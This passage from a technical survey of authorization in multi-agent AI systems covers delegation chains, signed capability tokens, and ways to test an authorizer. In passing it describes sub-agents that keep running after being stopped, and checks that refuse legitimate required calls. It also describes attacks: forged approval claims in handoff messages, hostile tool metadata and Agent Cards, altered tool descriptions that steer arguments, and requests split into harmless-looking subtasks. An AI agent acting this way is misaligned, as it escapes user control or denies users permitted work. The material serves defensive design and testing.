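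*P*ₖ ⊑ … ⊑ *P*₁ ⊑ *P*₀,

where ⊑ means that every rule on the left is at least as strict as the same rule on the right. Source lookup judges a call by *P*₀, and chain carrying judges it by *P*ₖ.

Both use the same verdict rule. The system gives the call one number for scope, *ρ*, and another for stage, *ζ*, and the larger number determines the verdict.

| Level | Scope (*ρ*) | Stage (*ζ*) | Verdict if this is the larger number |
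|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The call fits | Permitted now | Allow |
| 1 | Unclear | After approval | Ask |
| 2 | The call doesn't fit | Never | Deny |

In one of the finance tasks, the user wants pending vendor payments checked and put in a batch, with nothing paid before approval. The compiler's rule for the payment tool allows "payments in the prepared batch" after approval. Suppose a sub-agent tries to pay an invoice from that batch. The call fits the scope, so *ρ* = 0, and it needs approval, so *ζ* = 1. The larger number is 1, so the system asks the user. If the invoice weren't in the batch, *ρ* would be 2 and the system would deny the payment. A claim in a handoff message that the user had approved the batch wouldn't change either number.

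The next table compares the designs across all eight multi-agent conditions. Completion is the change in percentage points from the undefended runs.

| Model | Reserved actions, no check | Reserved actions, lookup | Required calls blocked, lookup | Required calls blocked, chain | Completion, lookup | Completion, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 16.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
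| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 32.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 7.7% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 51.7% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Chain carrying left fewer violations than source lookup, reducing them to zero in five configurations and to 0.2% with Gemini, but it did so partly by blocking calls that the task required. With Qwen, it blocked more than half of them. Source lookup blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and added fewer tokens, 6.6% to 19.3% compared with 16.2% to 42.0% for chain carrying.

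The violations that remain under source lookup mostly reflect how the test handled confirmations. There was no live user, so the software automatically approved every request and let the call run. Xu and colleagues then rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every time, and the violation rate fell to 0.1% or less in every configuration. Completion dropped by another 5.8 points with Sol and by at most 1.1 with the others. A real user would approve some requests and refuse others, and an agent might find another way to finish after a refusal, which the rescoring couldn't show.

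Some of the benefit may also have come from the agents reading the policy. The prompts in the defended runs included added policy text, and the share of Sol's runs with a lost restriction fell from 44.7% to 1.1%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this reminder from the effect of the gate.

The absence of an attacker matters more for a system that deals with unfamiliar agents and tools, because the compiler and the model that judges unclear scopes both read every tool's name and description. Source lookup therefore still depends on remote metadata, even though it doesn't depend on handoff messages. The attacks on Progent and DRIFT targeted this weakness. As with those systems, the remedy is for the compiler to read the operator's list of tool effects instead of the remote metadata.

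### Tokens that can only get narrower

MasDrift's chain passed on rules in ordinary language. An older approach puts the permission in a signed token, a short piece of data that a service can check without interpreting the conversation that produced it.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. It relies on an HMAC, a fingerprint of a message that nobody can compute without a secret key. In their example, a storage service with key *K* issues a token with an identifier, and holders then limit it to certain blocks of data and to reading:

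*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "blocks 100 to 500")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only")

Each fingerprint is the key for the next, and the token contains only the last one. Someone who receives the read-only token has *s*₂ and can add another restriction. They would need *s*₁ to remove "read only", and they can't work it out from *s*₂. The service recomputes the sequence from *K* and then checks that the request obeys every restriction.

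A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in or that nobody has revoked the permission. The main drawback of macaroons is that only a party with the secret key can check them. If several companies' services had to check the same token, they would all need the key, and any of them could then forge tokens.

*AgentCap* applies the idea to agents, with public-key signatures in place of the shared secret. An agent that holds a token may pass on a narrower one, and the new token is valid only if five conditions hold:

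- the action is the same
- the resource is the same
- the budget, counted in calls, is no larger
- the expiry is no later
- the number of further handoffs allowed is smaller

Here is how a permission to search for fares might pass through two handoffs.

| | Orchestrator | Travel sub-agent | Fare-search sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read | Read |
| Resource | Fare database | Fare database | Fare database |
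| Calls allowed | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Expires | 12:05 | 12:04 | 12:03 |
| Further handoffs allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fare-search sub-agent can't buy a ticket with its token or give the token to anyone else. Before each call, a gateway follows the signatures back to the policy engine that issued the first token and checks for revocation at every step. This takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain.

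The five conditions compare a token only with its parent. The orchestrator could give two sub-agents ten calls each, and both tokens would pass, although together they allow twenty. As with single-use permissions, something outside the tokens has to keep count of what the user allowed.

AgentCap also confines delegation to one session and leaves delegation between separately run organizations to future work, so its tokens suit the user's own sub-agents. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol for the wider case, and it works over both MCP and A2A. In the paper's main example, a user's system signs a token that permits searching and email for 30 minutes, with a limit of $5. The orchestrator passes the token to a research agent run by another organization, adding a signed block that permits only searching and lowers the limit to $1. When the research agent calls the search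 server, it attaches the token, and the server checks both signatures and every restriction. If the research agent tried to send email, the check would fail because the orchestrator's block permits only searching.

Prakash calls these invocation-bound capability tokens, which suggests tighter limits than the recommended default profile sets. The profile limits the tools, the budget, the number of delegations and the expiry, but not the recipient or contents of a call, so a token for email permits email to anybody. Someone who copies a token can also reuse it until it expires. The verifier doesn't add up what an agent has spent against the budget written in the token, so an agent with a $1 limit could spend $1 many times unless other software stopped it.

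The protocol rejected all 600 attacks in its evaluation, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Each of the six broke a rule that the protocol explicitly checks. One was a delegation with no stated purpose. The protocol requires a purpose so that auditors can see why each handoff happened, but an agent can state any purpose.

The original macaroons paper gives examples of limits on time and on the arguments of a call, so Prakash's further claim that macaroons can't express these limits seems wrong. The stronger reason to prefer public-key tokens between companies is that macaroons rely on a shared secret.

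### Would fixed rules have blocked less work?

In MasDrift's chain, a model narrowed the policy at each handoff using the inherited policy, the subtask, the next agent's role and the list of tools, but not the user's original request. Ordinary code then ensured that the policy never became more permissive, so no later agent could restore a needed permission that the model had removed by mistake. If each handoff kept a needed permission 95% of the time, 86% of those permissions would survive three handoffs.

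Xu and colleagues conclude that the delegating agents couldn't predict what the work they handed down would require. The share of required calls that were blocked also varied by model, from 7.1% with Nano to 54.5% with Qwen. The blocking therefore comes at least partly from how the models wrote the restrictions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about delegation chains in general than its headline comparison suggests.

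Fixed rules like AgentCap's five conditions would prevent a supervisor from adding a vague phrase to the scope that a later check applies too strictly. The sub-agent either has a token for the fare database or it doesn't. But somebody still has to choose which tokens to hand over. If a supervisor doesn't foresee that the travel sub-agent will need the user's calendar, it won't pass on that token, just as it might have disabled the calendar tool in MasDrift.

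Fixed rules would probably block less than rules written by a model, but nobody has tested them on MasDrift's tasks. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Those tests measured security, not how much legitimate work a team of agents could still finish.

A system can avoid the prediction problem by issuing permission only when an agent proposes an action. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a smart home. A root agent gives tasks to manager agents, which work out the actions but have no standing authority over the devices. For each change, a manager must ask the root for a short-lived lease that specifies the manager, the device, the operation and its permitted range, and the version of the home's state the decision was based on. The software that controls the device refuses a command if the lease is missing, has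 expired, does not cover the command or is based on an old state.

This system adds a token to source lookup. In live runs, it rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid leases, with no false rejections. The test was small, with four agents and about ten devices, and Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but never misbehave. The root is also an LLM agent. For payments, ordinary code should issue the lease after checking the user's grant, because an LLM could be manipulated into issuing one.

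For the flight booking, source lookup is the better default wherever the user's own authorizer can see the call. It also works well when the user changes their mind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running after somebody has stopped the agent that started them. If every call needs a lookup, closing the task's record blocks the sub-agents' next calls even if the stop signal never reaches them. Prakash's protocol has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour, which still leaves an agent enough time to buy a ticket after the user cancels.

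A token is useful where the user's authorizer can't see the action. For instance, the user's bank could accept a signed permission for one payment of up to $450 to this seller, if the bank recorded the permission's use. A token can't protect a passport number in the same way, because the booking agent doesn't need a token to pass the number to a subcontractor.

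## Testing the check and finding what it leaves open

Before the orchestrator handles a real payment card, its operator should test whether the check works as designed. Most tests need only some recorded actions, a set of alternative Agent Cards and a server that the operator controls. A system can pass all of them and still send a message that harms the user, because the policy permits some actions that cause harm.

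### Tracing the authorizer's inputs

The operator starts by listing everything the authorizer reads, including cached records, text that software inserts into prompts and anything it fetches during a decision. For each item, the operator finds out who can change it and where that party got it, then repeats this for each earlier source until reaching the user, the operator or an outsider.

Tracing a policy back only to the person who approved it can miss an outsider who influenced the draft. Lee and Lee designed a system in which an agent drafts a data-sharing policy but only a person can approve it for publication, so the agent can't change anyone's permissions directly. They then made 90 single edits to agent-drafted text, with no filter in place, and 75 of the edits changed what the policy permitted or required. An operator's list of tool effects has the same weakness if a model drafted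 it from the tools' own descriptions and the operator approved it without checking.

An input labelled "trusted" also needs to be traced to its source. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model fills in five attributes of a proposed call, and fixed rules turn them into a decision. The model's inputs include a "trusted description" of the tool. That label is accurate if the operator wrote the description, but not if the software copied it from an unknown MCP server.

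An authorizer that doesn't use a model can still depend on remote metadata. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires that the same inputs always give the same decision, with no model in the evaluation. Stacklok's read-only policy would meet that requirement, but a server could still gain access by changing its own label.

### Swapping the card

A paired trial runs the same decision twice with different metadata. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, uses a similar comparison, in which only the sentences stating the facts change while the policy, task, arguments and expected decision stay fixed. To test metadata independence, the operator can run each pair as follows:

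1. Record a proposed action, with its destination and every value in it.
2. Save a copy of the policy and the trusted state, including the clock and spending totals.
3. Run the authorizer with one card, restore the saved copy, and run it again with another card.
4. Compare the two decisions and the wording of any confirmation prompt.

Replaying a recorded action keeps the orchestrator's model out of the test. If the model generated the action anew in each run, a different card might change the action, and the operator couldn't tell whether the card had affected the proposed action or the authorization decision.

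The recorded actions should include some that the policy allows, some that need confirmation and some that it denies, because otherwise an authorizer that denies every action in the set would pass. The cards should differ in every field, and in claims that a badly written rule might rely on, such as accreditation or a read-only label. Tool descriptions, schemas and messages from remote agents should vary in the same way. One card should be extremely long, since that might make the authorizer time out.

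The operator should also confirm that the trials can detect a failure, for example by adding a rule that allows payment to any seller whose card claims accreditation and then running the trials again. If no decision changes, the recorded actions or the cards don't include a case that the added rule would affect.

If an authorizer always gives the same answer to the same inputs, any decision that changes when only the metadata changes shows that the authorizer depends on metadata. For an authorizer that may use metadata only to narrow permissions, the operator instead runs each action once with no metadata and once with a card, and counts a failure only when the card makes the answer more permissive.

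### How many trials are enough

Trials can cover only some of the cards that a publisher could write, but inspection can cover all of them if the authorizer consists of fixed rules and no remote text reaches it. Paired trials then serve mainly to test the inspection, for example by catching a library that fetches the card without the operator's knowledge. In MetaPermit, each attribute has a limited set of values, so the operator can list every combination and check the decision for each, but can't do the same for the model that fills in the attributes.

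Inspection is also enough to check some authorizers that use a model. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proves that if an agent's observations follow the same distribution in two situations, it is equally likely to act in both, whatever model, prompt or check it uses. By the same reasoning, if an authorizer's model never receives anything derived from the card, swapping the card can't change the probability of any answer. The operator has to sample the authorizer's answers when its model does read remote text.

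Suppose the decision changes in a share *p* of pairs. The probability of seeing no changes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If 300 trials produce no changes, the rate of changes is below about 1% at 95% confidence, since the upper limit is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in *n* cases estimate this limit as 3/*n* when *n* is more than 30. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no changes.

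The calculation assumes independent trials. Trying ten cards 30 times each gives much less information about other cards than trying 300 different cards once each. Prakash's 600 rejected attacks have the same problem, because they were six attacks repeated. The limit also applies only to cards like those in the sample, but an attacker will look for the worst card and can try many times. If each attempt had a 1% chance of turning a denial into permission, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

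A model may also give different answers to the same input. If it allows an action 90% of the time regardless of the card, two runs will disagree in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The operator therefore needs a control group of pairs with the same card in both runs. DelegationBench makes two independent calls for each case and model, which is enough to reveal some of this variation but too few to measure it for a single action.

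### Testing for bypass routes

Paired trials test only decisions that reach the authorizer. To look for ways around the authorizer, the operator can give the orchestrator a fake card number that appears nowhere else and try to send that number to a logging server by every available route. The routes include a second network library, a tool that runs code, a local tool process and a sub-agent's own connection. If the number arrives and the authorizer's log has no matching permission, that route bypasses the check.

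The operator should also break the authorizer on purpose by removing the policy, letting the agent's identity record expire and stopping the authorizer halfway through a decision. No message should leave in any of these cases.

A credential can permit more than the policy behind it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records both limits, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver other documents to Bob. A normal run won't reveal this if the agent never tries to write to Bob, so the tester should use the credential to try sending him a different document.

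### Testing for stale approvals

Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before the withdrawal must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has kept its old credentials. The test also includes a query still running when the user withdraws permission, because a system that checks only new queries could let that one finish.

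*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) limits each confirmation to one execution of one unchanged action, which makes the expected results easy to write down. Suppose the user has confirmed one $412 payment and has given no broader permission.

| What happens next | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model proposes the confirmed payment | Allow |
| The model proposes it again after it has succeeded | Ask |
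| The fare rises to $430 before payment | Ask |
| The fare stays the same but becomes non-refundable | Ask |
| The user cancels before the payment leaves | Deny |

A separate test case should cover user answers that aren't confirmations. If an agent asks why the user wants to cancel a booking and the user gives a reason, *Authorization Closure Graph* treats the reason as information and still requires the user to confirm the cancellation.

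### Counting wrongly refused work

An authorizer that denies every action would pass most of these tests. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always leave out the false-denial rate, the share of legitimate actions that a system refuses. Leaving it out can hide a large drop in task completion. In MasDrift, the chain of policies eliminated violations with Qwen3.7 Plus but reduced the share of completed tasks by 29.3 percentage points.

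The legitimate actions in the test should include values that come from tools, because users often ask agents to look things up. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested two methods that score how much an action looks like an attack. The researchers took 24 authorized actions and moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. Both methods then scored every action as more like an attack, although the user had authorized the same thing. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than making the action unauthorized did. A test set in which users state every value themselves would miss cases where the check refuses a legitimate action because a value came from a tool.

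### Measures to report together

Zhou and Zhang recommend separating forbidden attempts that the system blocked, violations it carried out, and permitted plans it refused. The operator can add the results of the paired trials to these, and can find each kind of failure by comparing the authorizer's log with records from the network and the receiving service.

| Measure | What a failure looks like in the logs |
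|---|---|
| Changed decisions in paired trials | Two entries with the same action, policy version and trusted state but different decisions |
| Forbidden actions carried out | An outgoing request or completed action without a matching permission, or a permission that the policy forbids |
| Use of stale approvals | A permission that cites a grant withdrawn, expired or used up earlier |
| Legitimate actions refused | A denial in a task that the tester marked as permitted |
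| Unnecessary confirmations | A request for approval that an existing grant already covered |
| Delay | A long gap between the proposal and the decision |
| Unusable trials | A test run without a readable action or decision |

The record of trusted state must leave out the remote card. If the software includes the card, the two entries in a pair will appear to have different trusted states, and a decision that depends on the card will look justified.

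Unusable trials can distort a test's other figures. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether agents put private information into tool calls. Its software recovered the arguments from 109 of 120 responses, and 10 of the 11 failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Reporting only the readable responses would have hidden that Haiku's result came from only 14 of its 24 runs. The test captured calls before they ran, so it measured what the models tried to send, not what a recipient received.

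Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check covering the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per call, checking would add 10 seconds to a task with 100 sequential calls. Skipping checks on calls that seem harmless would save time, but an attacker could exploit the unchecked calls.

### Seven requirements for authorization

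Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from the failures they reviewed and rate how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one. The examples in the table apply the requirements to the flight booking.

| Requirement | Example | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The operator can trace the payment back to the user through every agent | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The purchasing agent's permission states the recipient, amount and time limit | Substantial |
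| Monotonic attenuation | The purchasing agent can't receive more authority than the orchestrator has | Complete |
| Aggregation bounds | The agents' combined use of information stays within the task | Partial |
| Temporal validity | Cancelling the booking ends the permission to pay | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can stop each call | Complete |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can alter the payment record unnoticed | Substantial |

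A rating of "complete" covers only the job a mechanism is designed to do. Sandboxing is rated complete for runtime enforcement even though it controls only access to the host machine. The ratings also depend on the judgement of two of the researchers, who initially disagreed on nine of the 70.

None of the seven requirements explicitly prohibits an authorizer from relying on an Agent Card, so an operator who uses them as a checklist still needs the paired trials.

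Aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of permitted actions, are the weakest area. Of the ten families, only information-flow controls and tokens that record where data came from received even a partial rating. Surapani and colleagues also found no aggregation bounds in the three complete configurations they examined: MCP with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative A2A workflow between two companies.

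### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Surapani and colleagues consider this risk low in their flight-booking example because it involves a single payment. That is reasonable for money, but a trip usually involves several disclosures. Suppose the orchestrator sends travel dates to the booking agent and a home address to a luggage courier. Each recipient needs what it receives, but if one company runs both services, it also learns when the user's home will be empty.

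*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states that an agent's permission to read each of several sources doesn't establish permission for the result of combining them, and it calls the general case unsolved. It cites an attack that split requests into subtasks that looked harmless but together violated a company's policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios.

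The operator can reduce the risk by labelling data and recording what each task has disclosed. A policy can then require approval before certain combinations, such as travel dates and a home address, reach the same company. To write that policy, the operator needs to know which recipients are connected and which combinations matter. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to consider. Even accurate labels show only which sources contributed to a result, not what somebody could infer from it. Strict rules will also block some useful work, because combining information is often the reason for using an agent.

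### Data that has already left

As Zhou and Zhang note, revoking access can't recall data a recipient already has, so the most reliable control is to send less. This requires deciding what data each task needs, and a task may fail if the limit is too strict.

In *MNC* (2026), the application or its policy authority, not the receiving agent, sets the limits on a disclosure. For example, agents arranging a meeting may know why each person is unavailable, but the coordinator needs only a time that works. MNC also limits how the data is used later, but this works only where the user's side controls the software that holds it.

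*ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites each tool call after the model has filled in the arguments and before the call runs. It works best when the tool's schema marks the minimum data needed. Otherwise, it relies on which fields the schema marks as required or optional. In either case, a hostile server could mark a passport number as required, so the operator should supply these markings and the authorizer should check the rewritten call before it is sent.

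The limits need to apply from the first message. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked protected information in 970 exchanges between agents. By the twentieth turn, the agents had disclosed 311 protected values through the channels in the main analysis, an average of 0.321 per exchange. About two-thirds of those disclosures had happened by the third turn, so a limit that takes effect only after a long conversation would miss most of them. Still, 69 came after the tenth turn.

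The choice of plan also affects how much data the agent discloses. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that uses the user's own system to prepare a report with one that sends a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. Each plan might use only the permissions it needs, but the first reveals less. The orchestrator can look for a less revealing plan before it asks for more access. That search takes time, and the less revealing plan may produce a worse report.

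### When nobody knows whether an action happened

After a timeout, the runtime may have no confirmation of whether a payment went through, and withdrawing permission only blocks another attempt. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request on record as unresolved until the service confirms what happened.

The runtime also uses this record to enforce limits that several agents share. If the user wants one ticket and two agents each have permission to buy it, the runtime reserves the permitted purchase for one of them before sending the purchase request. It must check that the purchase is unclaimed and reserve it in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim it.

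If the outcome is unknown, the runtime has to keep the reservation, so the user may have to wait even if no ticket was bought. Releasing it early risks a second purchase. A retry key like CapLease's doesn't help if the model switches to another seller after the timeout, because only the user's own record can connect the second request to the first.

### Wrong values within the limits

A call can contain the wrong value without breaking any rule. If the user has approved purchases of up to $450 from this seller, the model could buy a $440 ticket for the wrong day. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that altering a tool's description can make an agent use argument values chosen by an attacker, even when the description passes existing filters.

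The authorizer can reduce this risk by comparing each important value with the user's request. In MetaPermit's example, an attack makes Alice's agent try to send money to Eve. Alice's request doesn't justify that recipient, so a fixed rule denies the payment. The same rule could refuse a legitimate payment if the account number comes from an invoice, unless the user asked the agent to take it from there.

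Model-based checks, such as those in Tool-Guard by Shi and colleagues, can judge some of these cases, but they take extra time and tokens and can make mistakes. For a ticket, the user can check the date and destination just before payment, though this adds one more interruption.

### A deceptive agent among the permitted ones

The orchestrator may also choose a dishonest agent that the operator has admitted. Screening reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. SecCard, for example, missed three cards. If the user then approves the seller and the price, the authorizer will correctly allow the payment, even if the ticket never arrives.

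*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* proves that when a dishonest seller's card and replies match those of an honest one, an additional instruction, a second model or rereading the same records cannot help. In that case, the orchestrator needs a new source of information.

An official register of travel sellers could provide that information. The user could also pay through a service that holds the money until the airline confirms the ticket. A register takes time to check and may exclude honest new businesses, while a payment service may charge a fee and won't work with every seller. Neither prevents the seller from misusing the passenger's name and passport number, so the orchestrator should withhold those until the seller needs them to issue the ticket.
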